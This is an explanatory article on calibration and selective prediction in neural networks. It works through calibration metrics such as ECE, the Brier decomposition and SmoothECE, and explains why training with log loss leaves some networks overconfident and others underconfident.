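# Confidence calibration and selective prediction in neural networks, and whether they need a signal of the model's own correctness

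## What does calibrated confidence mean, and how is it measured?

In machine learning, calibration is how closely a model's confidence in its predictions matches how often those predictions are right. For example, if a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, trace the practice of checking calibration to tables that meteorologists drew up around 1920.

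Neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting many internal settings, also attach probabilities to their outputs, and people who rely on the outputs need those probabilities to be reliable. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples. A self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its camera network cannot confidently predict whether the road is clear, and a diagnosis network should pass doubtful cases to a doctor. Selective prediction is the use of confidence in this way to decide when not to answer.

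A model can learn how confident to be in its predictions from feedback on which earlier ones were right. A signal of correctness is any training or fitting input that depends on whether the model's prediction was right, such as a label, a grade or a reward. Whether confidence can also become calibrated without such a signal is a harder question, and answering it requires a definition of calibration and a way to measure it.

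### From raw scores to a confidence

A classifier is a model that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of classes: a photograph into cat, dog or horse, say. A neural network does this in two steps. First it computes a raw score for each class, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. Then the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. It raises the constant $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

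$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and horse become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, in this case cat. Its confidence is the probability it assigns to that prediction being right, which is 0.67.

This arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the 0.67 is accurate. Softmax outputs are positive and sum to one whatever the logits are, so even a network with random settings produces numbers that look like probabilities. Checking them requires labels, the correct classes, which people usually supply. Training also uses labels, adjusting the network until it gives high probability to the labels of the training examples. Since a network can partly memorise those examples, researchers check its confidence on held-out data, labelled examples not used in training.

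### Calibration is neither accuracy nor ranking

Guo and colleagues write perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the label and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. In words: take all the inputs on which the network has confidence $p$, and the share it gets right is $p$. This is a property of groups. A single prediction is right or wrong, and no single outcome can show that 0.7 was the wrong number to attach to it.

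Calibration differs from accuracy, which is the share of all predictions that are right. A network that is right 99% of the time and has a confidence of 0.8 on every prediction is very accurate but badly calibrated. A network can also be perfectly calibrated but of little use, for example if it is right half the time and its confidence is always 0.5.

Ranking is a separate property: how well confidence places right predictions above wrong ones, regardless of the actual values. Halving every confidence a well-calibrated network produces would leave its ranking unchanged but make it badly underconfident. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one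 scores 0.5 on average. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) stresses that a good AUROC does not mean that the confidence values are meaningful. A good ranking can still be what a user needs. If the only decision is which tenth of the answers to discard, the order of the confidences determines which answers remain, and therefore the selective risk, which is the error rate on those answers.

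### A hundred predictions

Suppose a network classifies 100 held-out photographs. On 60 of them its confidence is 0.9, and 48 of those predictions are right. On the other 40 its confidence is 0.6, and 26 are right.

A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated network has all its points on the diagonal. The example network has two points. At confidence 0.9 its accuracy is 48/60, or 0.80, so the point lies below the diagonal and the network is overconfident there. At confidence 0.6 its accuracy is 26/40, or 0.65, so the point lies slightly above the diagonal and the network is underconfident. As Guo and colleagues mention, the diagram doesn't show how many predictions each point represents, so a reader can't see that the overconfident group is larger.

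The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. It sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ groups of similar confidence, known as bins, and averages the gaps between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its share of the predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

For the hundred photographs the gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, and

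$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.08.$$

Without the absolute value bars, the first group's overconfidence (0.06 after weighting) and the second group's underconfidence (0.02) would partly cancel, leaving 0.04. This equals the difference between the network's average confidence, 0.78, and its overall accuracy, 0.74. Comparing those two averages is a popular quick check, but here it misses half of the miscalibration.

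A forecaster that gave every one of the same hundred predictions a confidence of 0.74 would have an ECE of zero, because all the predictions would fall into a single group with an accuracy of 0.74. It would score better than the network on the standard measure of calibration, but its confidence would not help distinguish good answers from bad. Its AUROC would be exactly 0.5, against 0.59 for the network. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) make the same point in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* with a set of pictures that are half dogs and half cats, for which a model that outputs 0.5 every time is perfectly calibrated. ECE is correct in giving the constant forecaster a perfect score, since the forecaster is calibrated, but calibration is only part of what one wants from a confidence.

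### Scores that reward the true probability

A scoring rule assigns a score to a predicted probability based on what happened, and in the versions used here a lower score is better. The rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if reporting any other probability gives a worse one. The best-known such rule is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome $y$, which is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one.

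The proof that it is proper is short. Let the prediction be right with true probability $p$, and let the forecaster report $q$. With probability $p$ the penalty is $(1-q)^2$, and otherwise it is $q^2$, so the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = q^2 - 2pq + p = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The forecaster cannot control the last term. The first term is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise, so the true probability is the unique best report. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead of the squared difference, its expected value would be $p(1-q) + (1-p)q$. This is linear in $q$, so for any $p$ above one half the best report would be 1.

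Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, is strictly proper too. It penalises confident mistakes much more heavily, and the penalty grows without limit as the probability of the correct label approaches zero. Most classifiers are trained to minimise log loss, so it is important to the question of where calibration comes from.

The same algebra splits the Brier score in two. Write $a(c)$ for the accuracy among predictions with confidence $c$. Then

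$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{E\bigl[(c - a(c))^2\bigr]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{E\bigl[a(c)(1-a(c))\bigr]}_{\text{discrimination}}.$$

The calibration part is the average squared gap in the reliability diagram. The discrimination part, which some writers call refinement or sharpness, depends on how the predictions are grouped, not on the confidence assigned to each group. It is small when the predictions in each group are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. For a given overall accuracy, it is largest when all the predictions fall into a single group. Every strictly proper scoring rule can be split in a similar way.

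The table gives results for the network, the constant forecaster, and a corrected network that keeps its two groups but outputs their actual accuracies, 0.80 and 0.65.

| | ECE | Calibration part | Discrimination part | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network (0.9 and 0.6) | 0.08 | 0.007 | 0.187 | 0.194 | 0.588 | 0.59 |
| Always 0.74 | 0 | 0 | 0.192 | 0.192 | 0.573 | 0.50 |
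| Corrected (0.80 and 0.65) | 0 | 0 | 0.187 | 0.187 | 0.559 | 0.59 |

The corrected network has the best results on both proper scores, as expected, but the constant forecaster still narrowly beats the original network on both. The original network's confidence does carry information about which of its answers are correct, which improves its Brier score by about 0.005, but miscalibration worsens the score by 0.007. Because a proper score adds these effects together, the total alone doesn't show whether a model's confidence is informative but miscalibrated or well calibrated but uninformative.

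*Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) measured the calibration of Meta's LLaMA-3 in several languages. In Chinese, the model had the worst ECE of any language, 0.42, but nearly the best Brier score outside English, 0.196. Splitting the Brier score into calibration and discrimination parts explains how this can happen. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so an ECE of 0.42 puts the calibration part at 0.176 or more, which leaves at most 0.02 for discrimination. Such a small remainder means that the outcomes were almost certain in advance, and the model did in fact get nearly everything wrong. Middling confidence in answers that were almost always wrong gave it a better Brier score than a model would get if it were right about half the time and reported about 50% confidence. The paper advises against interpreting calibration metrics at all where accuracy is at or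 below chance.

ECE is not a proper scoring rule, and in small samples an uninformative forecaster can beat a truthful one, not just tie with it. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) describes a forecaster who knows and reports the true probability of each event. If those probabilities all differ, each report forms its own group, and the measured gap is the distance between the reported probability and an outcome of 0 or 1. The truthful forecaster's ECE is then at least 1/3, however many events there are, while someone who always says 0.5 scores close to zero. ECE can therefore reward forecasters for hiding what they know.

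### What the bins hide

The network in the example used only two confidence values. Real networks produce confidences with many decimals that rarely repeat, so the groups in the definition of calibration usually have at most one member. Putting nearby confidences into bins gets around this, but the measured error then depends on the choice of bins, which is not part of the definition. For the hundred photographs, ten bins of equal width separate 0.6 from 0.9 and give an ECE of 0.08. With two bins split at 0.5, both values fall in the same bin, their gaps between confidence and accuracy partly cancel, and the ECE is 0.04.

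Binning can hide calibration error because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel out. Kumar and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data, the binned error can never exceed the true error, and they construct a case in which the binned error is zero while the true error is at least 0.49. They also tested an image network with 64.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They adjusted its confidences using one set of held-out images, then measured the remaining error on 25,000 others with increasing numbers of bins. With 15 bins, a common choice, the calibration error appeared to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

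Small samples can make ECE overstate miscalibration. Suppose a bin holds ten predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8 and a 0.8 probability of being right. Exactly eight will be right only about 30% of the time. Otherwise, the bin's accuracy will differ from its confidence, and because ECE takes absolute values, a shortfall in one bin does not offset a surplus in another. The average gap in such a bin is nearly 0.10, even though the model is perfectly calibrated. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated network with realistic confidences and drew a million samples of 200 predictions each. They found that ECE with 15 equal-width bins was routinely substantial, and that the distortion was worst for the best-calibrated models.

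Using more bins reduces how much overconfidence and underconfidence cancel within each bin, but it adds noise, and the best number of bins grows with the sample. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive upper bounds on the bias and use them to find the number of bins that minimises it. Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins that each hold the same number of predictions over bins of equal width. They also favour two better estimators. One subtracts the part of each bin's gap between confidence and accuracy that is probably noise. The other, ECE-sweep, uses as many bins as it can while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next.

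They tested whether each measure could identify the best of three methods for correcting a network's confidences. Across ten image networks, ordinary binned ECE picked the best method for three and ECE-sweep for seven. Picking at random would be right for about three. The best method was itself an estimate, based on curves fitted to the same kind of data.

Published ECE figures still have some value. When *Beyond the Final Layer* recomputed LLaMA-3's ECE on non-English questions with 10, 15, 20 and 25 bins, the result stayed between 22.8% and 23.3%. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) compared binned ECE with a smoothed alternative on standard image networks and found that the two nearly agree. An ECE near 23% will therefore stay large under any sensible choice of bins. But many comparisons in the literature rest on differences of about one percentage point, such as 1.5% for one method and 2.5% for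 another, and these may well depend on the bins chosen.

The total Brier score can be computed without bins, but its separate parts require grouping or smoothing when no two predictions share a confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends reporting the calibration part and describes it as free of binning. The formula has no bins, but it contains $a(c)$, the accuracy at each exact confidence, which has to be estimated from nearby predictions if each confidence occurs only once. Kumar and colleagues show that this estimate is impossible without some assumption about how smoothly accuracy varies with confidence.

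### SmoothECE

The trouble with bins arises because a tiny change in the forecasts can make ECE itself jump. Suppose it rains on half the days in a town, and a forecaster gives a 0.5 chance of rain every morning. The ECE is zero. If the forecaster instead says 0.501 on the rainy days and 0.499 on the dry ones, each forecast differs from the outcome by 0.499, so the ECE rises to almost one half, although each forecast moved by only 0.001. *How Flawed Is ECE?* uses a similar two-point example to point out that binned ECE can depend on whether the number of bins is odd or even. With an odd number of equal-width bins, both forecasts fall in the middle bin and the binned ECE is zero, while an even number puts a boundary between them at 0.5 and gives nearly one half.

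Błasiok and Nakkiran's remedy, SmoothECE, replaces the hard edges with gradual ones. For each prediction take the residual $y - f$, the outcome minus the confidence $f$. Spread that residual over neighbouring confidences with a bell curve of width $\sigma$, folded back at 0 and 1 so that no weight leaks off the ends of the scale. At each point $t$ on the scale, average the residuals that reach it, so that positive and negative ones cancel if they come from nearly the same confidence. Then take absolute values and add up along the scale:

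$$\text{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \Bigl|\,E\bigl[K_\sigma(t, f)\,(y - f)\bigr]\Bigr|\,dt$$

where $K_\sigma$ is the bell curve. This still leaves a width to choose, which might look like the number of bins in another guise. Błasiok and Nakkiran settle it with a neat device. They prove that the score never rises as $\sigma$ grows, so there is exactly one width at which the score equals the width. That value is the SmoothECE. A badly calibrated model gets coarse smoothing, a well-calibrated one gets fine smoothing, and the user sets nothing.

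In the rainy town, the residuals of 0.499 and −0.499 occur at almost the same forecast value, so they cancel and the score stays near zero. On the hundred photographs, 0.6 and 0.9 are far apart, so very little cancels and SmoothECE comes to about 0.077, close to the plain ECE of 0.08. Binning was fine for the photographs. Błasiok and Nakkiran write that when a forecaster uses only a few values, as Finnish rain forecasters do by rounding to the nearest 10%, bins that line up with those values are a very reasonable option.

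What SmoothECE adds is a guarantee. Define the distance to calibration, $d$, as the smallest average amount by which the forecasts would have to move, with outcomes left as they are, to become perfectly calibrated. Then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,d \;\le\; \text{smECE} \;\le\; 2\sqrt{d}.$$

The score is always good for a model close to calibration and bad for one far from it. ECE can give a bad score to a model close to calibration, as the rainy town example shows, and binned ECE can give a good score to a model far from it. However, the bounds on the score are loose for small errors. A distance of 0.01 from calibration is compatible with any score from 0.005 to 0.2.

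*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists a different measure, also called Smooth ECE, that smooths the outcomes rather than the residuals, at a fixed width of 0.01, so users should check which one they have. Even with smoothing, a forecaster who always says 0.74 still gets a SmoothECE of zero on the hundred photographs. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* finds that reporting the base rate scores better than reporting truthfully under all the earlier calibration measures it examines, including smooth ones. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) criticizes SmoothECE's version of the reliability diagram for not showing sharpness, which made it hard to see which of two correction methods had given up more sharpness for its good calibration. Any calibration measure needs to be reported with either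 a proper score or a measure of ranking.

### The classes the network did not pick

This section has so far covered only the top class, which may not be enough. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a diagnosis system gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer, and a 40% chance of one of a long list of other conditions. Top-class calibration tests only the 50% figure, but the patient may care more about whether the 10% figure is accurate.

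Full calibration asks for more. Among all inputs that receive the same complete list of probabilities, each class must turn up as often as the list says. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write it as

$$P(Y = y \mid f(X) = p) = p_y \quad \text{for every class } y \text{ and every list } p,$$

where $f(X)$ is the list of probabilities for the input $X$. They then work with the top-class version, as nearly everyone does, because the full one is close to unmeasurable. With a thousand classes, no two inputs get even roughly the same list. A compromise is to test each class separately: of all the patients with about a 10% chance of aggressive cancer, did about 10% have it?

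*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) proves that a binned error built on squared gaps is truthful, meaning that it rewards reporting true probabilities, provided the choice of bins does not depend on the outcomes, a condition that ECE-sweep does not meet. But a measure that is truthful for yes-or-no events stops being truthful when it is applied to a classifier's top-class confidence.

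### When people disagree about the label

All these measures treat the label as a fact, but for some tasks it is closer to the result of a vote. In ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, annotators judged whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The collection uses pairs on which earlier annotators had split, with 100 new judgments for each. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, used it to test an oracle, a hypothetical classifier that outputs the exact vote shares. If 60 people chose "implies", the oracle gives that class 0.6. The oracle's ECE was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, an ordinary text classifier, although it is hard to think of a better answer than the vote shares. The oracle scored worse because the test counted the majority choice as correct. The oracle always picks that choice,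 so its accuracy was 1.00, while its confidence averaged only 0.75.

The oracle is miscalibrated here because the majority vote turns a 60–40 question into one with a certain answer. If each item's label had come from one annotator picked at random, the oracle's 0.6 would have matched it 60% of the time, and the oracle would have been perfectly calibrated. The paper's title suggests giving up on calibration here, but the problem is limited to how the labels were chosen.

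Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model's probabilities with the human vote shares for each item, taking half the sum of the absolute differences. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number fitted on held-out labels, cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03 but reduced the average distance to the human votes only from 0.26 to 0.22. They call their distance a proper scoring rule, but it isn't one when each item has only one label. The distance is then equivalent to the absolute difference described earlier, and a model gets the best expected score by putting all its probability on the most popular class. This problem mostly disappears with 100 votes per item, but few datasets have that many.

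Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, measured the discrepancy for nine combinations of model and dataset. Dogah fitted the correction once to single labels and once to human vote shares, then compared the Brier scores against the vote shares. Fitting to the vote shares lowered the Brier score in all nine, by 0.002 to 0.134. The average difference was 0.003 on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with about 51 human labels each, which hardly matters. On ChaosNLI it was 0.079, though the largest differences there come from a part of the data on which the models were only 50 to 53% accurate. In one case, with the text model DistilBERT, fitting to the vote shares improved the Brier score against them from 0.184 to 0.140 but worsened the ordinary ECE from 0.091 to 0.130. These were small models, the largest with 340 million parameters.

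A model's uncertainty can come from two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, such as which annotator happens to answer, and further study can't remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge. A single confidence score combines the two, and a majority-vote label removes much of the aleatoric part before any measurement. Training on vote shares instead of single labels restores some of it. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) found that models trained this way match human uncertainty more closely.

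### No measurement without labels

Every formula above uses the outcome $y$, including those for bin accuracy, the SmoothECE residuals, the Brier score and log loss, so calibration cannot be measured from confidences alone. Suppose a model makes sixty predictions at 0.9 confidence and forty at 0.6. It would be perfectly calibrated if 54 of the first group and 24 of the second were right, but it could report the same confidences and get every prediction wrong. Some methods estimate accuracy without labels, but they have to assume something about how confidence relates to correctness, which is the relationship being tested.

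Measuring calibration requires labels, but a model may become calibrated without them. Held-out labels used only to measure a finished model are not a signal of correctness in the sense defined above, because nothing in the model depends on them. They become one once somebody uses the resulting score to fit a correction or to choose which of several models to keep.

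## Why does training leave some networks calibrated and others overconfident?

Ordinary training gives a classifier a signal of correctness, because it adjusts the network to lower the log loss on labelled examples. This can produce calibrated confidence without anyone aiming for it, but it can also make the network far too confident. The outcome depends largely on how well the training examples represent the inputs the network will receive later.

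### The gradient of log loss

The gradient of a loss is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number in the network, showing how fast the loss would rise if that number increased a little. Training moves each number a small step against its slope, then repeats with other examples. For an input with label $y$, the log loss is

$$L = -\log p_y = \log \sum_j e^{z_j} - z_y$$

The slope of the first term with respect to the logit $z_k$ is $e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is just the softmax probability $p_k$. The second term contributes −1 if $k$ is the label and nothing otherwise. So

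$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Take the earlier photograph with probabilities of 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for horse. If the label is cat, the slopes are −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09, so training raises the cat logit and lowers the other two. If the label is dog, the slope for cat is 0.67, and training pushes the cat logit down twice as hard as it would have pushed it up.

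For the class that the network predicts, $p_k$ is the confidence and $y_k$ records whether the prediction was right, so the slope is confidence minus correctness. Suppose a network makes a hundred predictions at 0.7 confidence. If 70 are right, the slopes add up to 70 × (−0.3) + 30 × 0.7 = 0, and there is no net push on confidence. If only 60 are right, the total is +10, which pushes confidence down. Ordinary supervised training therefore provides a signal of correctness at every step, without grading confidence separately.

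But the pushes don't act on each group of predictions separately, because the same weights (the network's adjustable numbers) produce the logits for every input. Most classifiers still reach a weak form of calibration at a minimum of the loss, where the average probability they give to "cat" across the training set equals the share of cats in it. This happens because they add a constant to each class's logit, the same for all inputs, and the slope of the loss with respect to that constant is zero at a minimum. Calibration at every level of confidence is a much stronger condition.

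### When a low loss implies calibration

Minimising log loss does not guarantee calibrated predictions, even though log loss is a proper scoring rule, because the model may be unable to represent the true probabilities. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* shows this (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023).

Their counterexample uses logistic regression, a model whose logit is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Half the examples belong to class 0, with a single input $x$ spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half belong to class 1, with $x$ spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of class 1 is therefore 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these three steps. The curve with the lowest log loss gives a probability of about 0.8 just below $x = 1$, where the true probability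 is 0.5. The model could instead predict 0.5 for every input, which would be perfectly calibrated but have a higher loss.

What logistic regression lacks is the ability to adjust its own output. Błasiok and colleagues turn this into a general condition. Post-processing means replacing each output $v$ with some $v + \eta(v)$, without looking at the input again. They allow only gentle adjustments, in which $\eta$ changes no faster than $v$ does. The post-processing gap, pGap, is how much the best such adjustment would lower the expected squared loss. Miscalibration they measure by the smooth calibration error, smCE, a relative of SmoothECE: the largest average value of $(y - f)\,\eta(f)$ over all gentle functions $\eta$ with values between −1 and 1. The theorem ties the two together for any predictor $f$:

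$$\text{smCE}^2 \;\le\; \text{pGap} \;\le\; 2\,\text{smCE}$$

A predictor is nearly calibrated if and only if no simple adjustment lowers the loss much.

The proof expands the squared loss after a shift in the forecasts. If some $\eta$ has an average product of $\beta$ with the residual, shifting every forecast by $\beta\,\eta(f)$ changes the expected loss by $-2\beta^2 + \beta^2 E[\eta^2]$. Since $\eta^2$ is at most 1, the loss falls by at least $\beta^2$. In the other direction, shifting by any allowed $\eta$ lowers the loss by $2E[(y-f)\eta] - E[\eta^2]$, which is at most twice the smCE.

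The network that classified a hundred photographs in the previous section illustrates the theorem, with $y$ recording whether each prediction was right. Moving 0.9 down to 0.80 and 0.6 up to 0.65 is a gentle adjustment that lowers the Brier score by 0.007, so the gap is 0.007. The smCE is 0.046, which means the gap must lie between 0.002 and 0.092. It does, though the range is wide. A similar theorem holds for log loss, with the adjustments applied to the logits instead of the probabilities.

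The theorem assumes yes-or-no labels. More importantly, its loss is the expected loss over the whole population of inputs, which a training set only samples. It also doesn't establish whether any particular network satisfies the condition. Błasiok and colleagues argue informally that well-trained deep networks do, because a few extra layers could carry out any gentle adjustment, and training or the engineers would probably have already found any adjustment worth making. They can prove this only for an idealised procedure that picks the predictor with the lowest squared loss plus $\lambda$ times a measure of complexity. If post-processing adds at most one unit of complexity and always produces a predictor in the available family, the smCE is at most $\sqrt{\lambda}$, so $\lambda = 0.01$ guarantees only that the smCE is at most 0.1.

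So training can produce calibration without an extra term in the loss, but every version of the loss in the theorem depends on labels. The theorem explains how a network can turn a signal of correctness into calibrated confidence. It gives no reason to expect calibration without that signal.

### A training set the network has memorised

The gap between the population and the training set is where things go wrong. Suppose a network has learned to classify every training example correctly. The label's logit is then always the largest. Multiply all the logits by a factor $\alpha$ and the log loss on an example becomes

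$$\log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{-\alpha (z_y - z_j)}\Bigr)$$

Every exponent is negative, so the loss keeps falling as $\alpha$ grows, and no finite set of logits minimizes it. Doubling the logits 2, 1 and 0 raises the confidence from 0.67 to 0.87, and doubling them again raises it to 0.98. The gradient of the loss with respect to the predicted class's logit is now confidence minus one on every example, which is negative, so training can only push confidence up.

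Confidence close to 1 is appropriate on the training set, where the network is correct every time. The network makes mistakes on new inputs, but those mistakes don't affect the gradient. If its confidence is close to 1 everywhere and it gets 27% of new images wrong, its ECE on new images is close to 0.27.

Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, tested this account by measuring calibration separately on training and test data. They trained networks to tell cars from trucks, using images from a set of five million synthetic ones. Some networks were trained on the same 10,000 images a hundred times, while others got new images throughout, so they had nothing to memorise.

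One network in the repeated-image group was a vision transformer, which processes patches of an image much as a language model processes words. For roughly the first thousand training steps, its ECE was below 0.05 on both training and test images, although it still misclassified more than 20% of test images. By about step 4,000, its training error and training ECE were approaching zero, but its test ECE had risen almost to its test error. The network trained on fresh images had a test ECE at or below 0.05 over a wide range of test errors.

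Carrell and colleagues find two regularities in such runs, which they expect to hold in most natural settings but not all. Networks trained with log loss have an ECE near zero on their training data, and the difference between test and training ECE is no larger than the difference between test and training error. If both hold, a network that does about as well on new data as on its training data can't be badly calibrated. *What You See is What You Get* (2022) proves part of this connection for binary classifiers. If a model behaves alike on training and test data in a suitably strong sense, its binned calibration error is similar on both.

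### Depth, width, normalisation and weight decay

The older evidence mostly fits this explanation. Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer image network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. When they varied depth and width separately, ECE grew substantially with each. Larger networks can more easily classify the whole training set correctly, and after that only higher confidence can lower the loss.

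Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, counteracts this growth, since large logits generally need large weights. Guo and colleagues found that stronger weight decay kept improving the calibration of a 110-layer ResNet well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. The effect of batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to make training easier, is harder to explain this way. Adding it to a 6-layer network made calibration worse while slightly improving accuracy. This happened at both high and low learning rates (large and small training steps), but Guo and colleagues could not determine exactly why. They also do not claim that any of the four factors causes miscalibration.

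"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" (Guo et al., 2017) tracks a ResNet's test error and log loss during training. After a cut in the learning rate partway through, test error fell from 29% to 27%, while log loss on the test images got worse. The network was making fewer mistakes but was much more confident in the ones it made. Stopping training earlier to preserve calibration would have meant giving up two percentage points of accuracy.

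This also shows that the gap between training and test error can't predict calibration by itself. Once training error is near zero, lower test error means a smaller gap, yet here confidence became less reliable as the gap shrank. The two findings are compatible because Carrell and colleagues' rule sets only an upper limit on miscalibration, and how close a network comes to that limit depends on how much training has increased its logits.

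### Later networks, some of them underconfident

By 2021, larger and more accurate networks no longer looked reliably worse calibrated. Minderer and colleagues measured 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, neither of which uses the sliding filters of a convolutional network, were more accurate and better calibrated than older models. Within most families, the larger models still had somewhat higher calibration error, as Guo and colleagues would have predicted, but they also made fewer mistakes.

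Błasiok and colleagues suggest that scale explains the change. Later models train on huge datasets, so lowering the loss on the training set is nearly the same as lowering it on the population. This is plausible, but measurements by Minderer and colleagues count against a simple version of it. They compared networks from the BiT family that were pretrained on large general collections of 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, then fine-tuned, meaning trained more briefly on the task of interest. More pretraining images improved accuracy but had no consistent effect on calibration. For one BiT network, the ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 respectively. Pretraining for longer made the networks more accurate but worse calibrated. Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture matters more.

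Pretraining does seem to improve calibration a lot compared with no pretraining. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) compared pretrained networks with networks trained from scratch on three fairly small datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Pretraining more than halved the calibration error on each, measured as the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy. This needn't conflict with the BiT results. A network trained from scratch on a small dataset has to learn everything from examples it can easily memorise, so some pretraining makes a big difference. The BiT networks, by contrast, were all pretrained on at least 1.3 million images, and all finished with training on the same ImageNet data.

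*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older image networks with three newer ones, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. On ImageNet, the newer networks were more accurate but worse calibrated. They were underconfident, whereas Guo and colleagues' ResNet was overconfident.

| Network | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 81.8% | 0.038 | 0.021 |
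| ConvNeXt | 86.2% | 0.094 | 0.016 |

The last column shows that fitting one number removes most of ConvNeXt's miscalibration. Its post-processing gap, in the theorem's terms, was therefore large, and the informal argument that good networks leave no easy gains fails for this network. A natural explanation is that the argument applies to networks trained to minimise a proper loss on the inputs and labels they will be tested on, whereas modern training recipes often alter both the inputs and the labels.

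The newer networks were underconfident on the original test set. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set for the same classes, their calibration error fell by between 0.022 and 0.037, while that of the older networks rose by between 0.016 and 0.051. A distribution shift usually lowers accuracy more than confidence, so part of the newer networks' improvement came from their accuracy falling closer to their confidence, which had been too low.

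Hekler and colleagues also fine-tuned four of the architectures on medical images: breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin lesions and retinal scans. The convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were better calibrated than the transformers on all four datasets. Corrupting the skin images raised both calibration error and classification error for every architecture, including the newer ones. This is evidence against the idea that some architectures are simply better calibrated. Hekler and colleagues attribute the newer networks' behaviour under shift to their training, especially extensive pretraining on similar images. They list architecture, pretraining data, augmentation (training on altered copies of images) and regularisation (constraints such as weight decay) as possible causes of the underconfidence, but they did not test them separately.

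### Changing the training targets or the loss

Several popular training techniques can lower a network's confidence, and the math behind them shows how it might become underconfident. *Uncertainty Weighted Gradients for Model Calibration* (2025) notes that many remedies for miscalibration change the training loss.

Label smoothing replaces the targets of 1 and 0 with less extreme values. With ten classes and a typical smoothing of 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the labelled class and 0.01 for each of the others. The gradient becomes the probability minus the smoothed target, so it reaches zero at a confidence of 0.91 and the logits stop growing. That confidence doesn't depend on how often the network is wrong. It is too low for a network that gets 99% of new inputs right and much too high for one that gets 70% right.

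Mixup trains the network on blends of two examples. A picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets a target of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. The network can no longer lower its loss by being certain about everything. However, users will show it unblended pictures, and the targets were not designed for those.

Focal loss multiplies the log loss by $(1 - p_y)^\gamma$, which shrinks the contribution of examples the network already gets right with high confidence. It isn't a proper scoring rule. In a yes-or-no problem where the true probability is 0.9, the expected focal loss with $\gamma = 2$ is lowest when the network predicts about 0.69. This bias can offset overconfidence from memorised data, but with unlimited data it would make an otherwise calibrated network underconfident.

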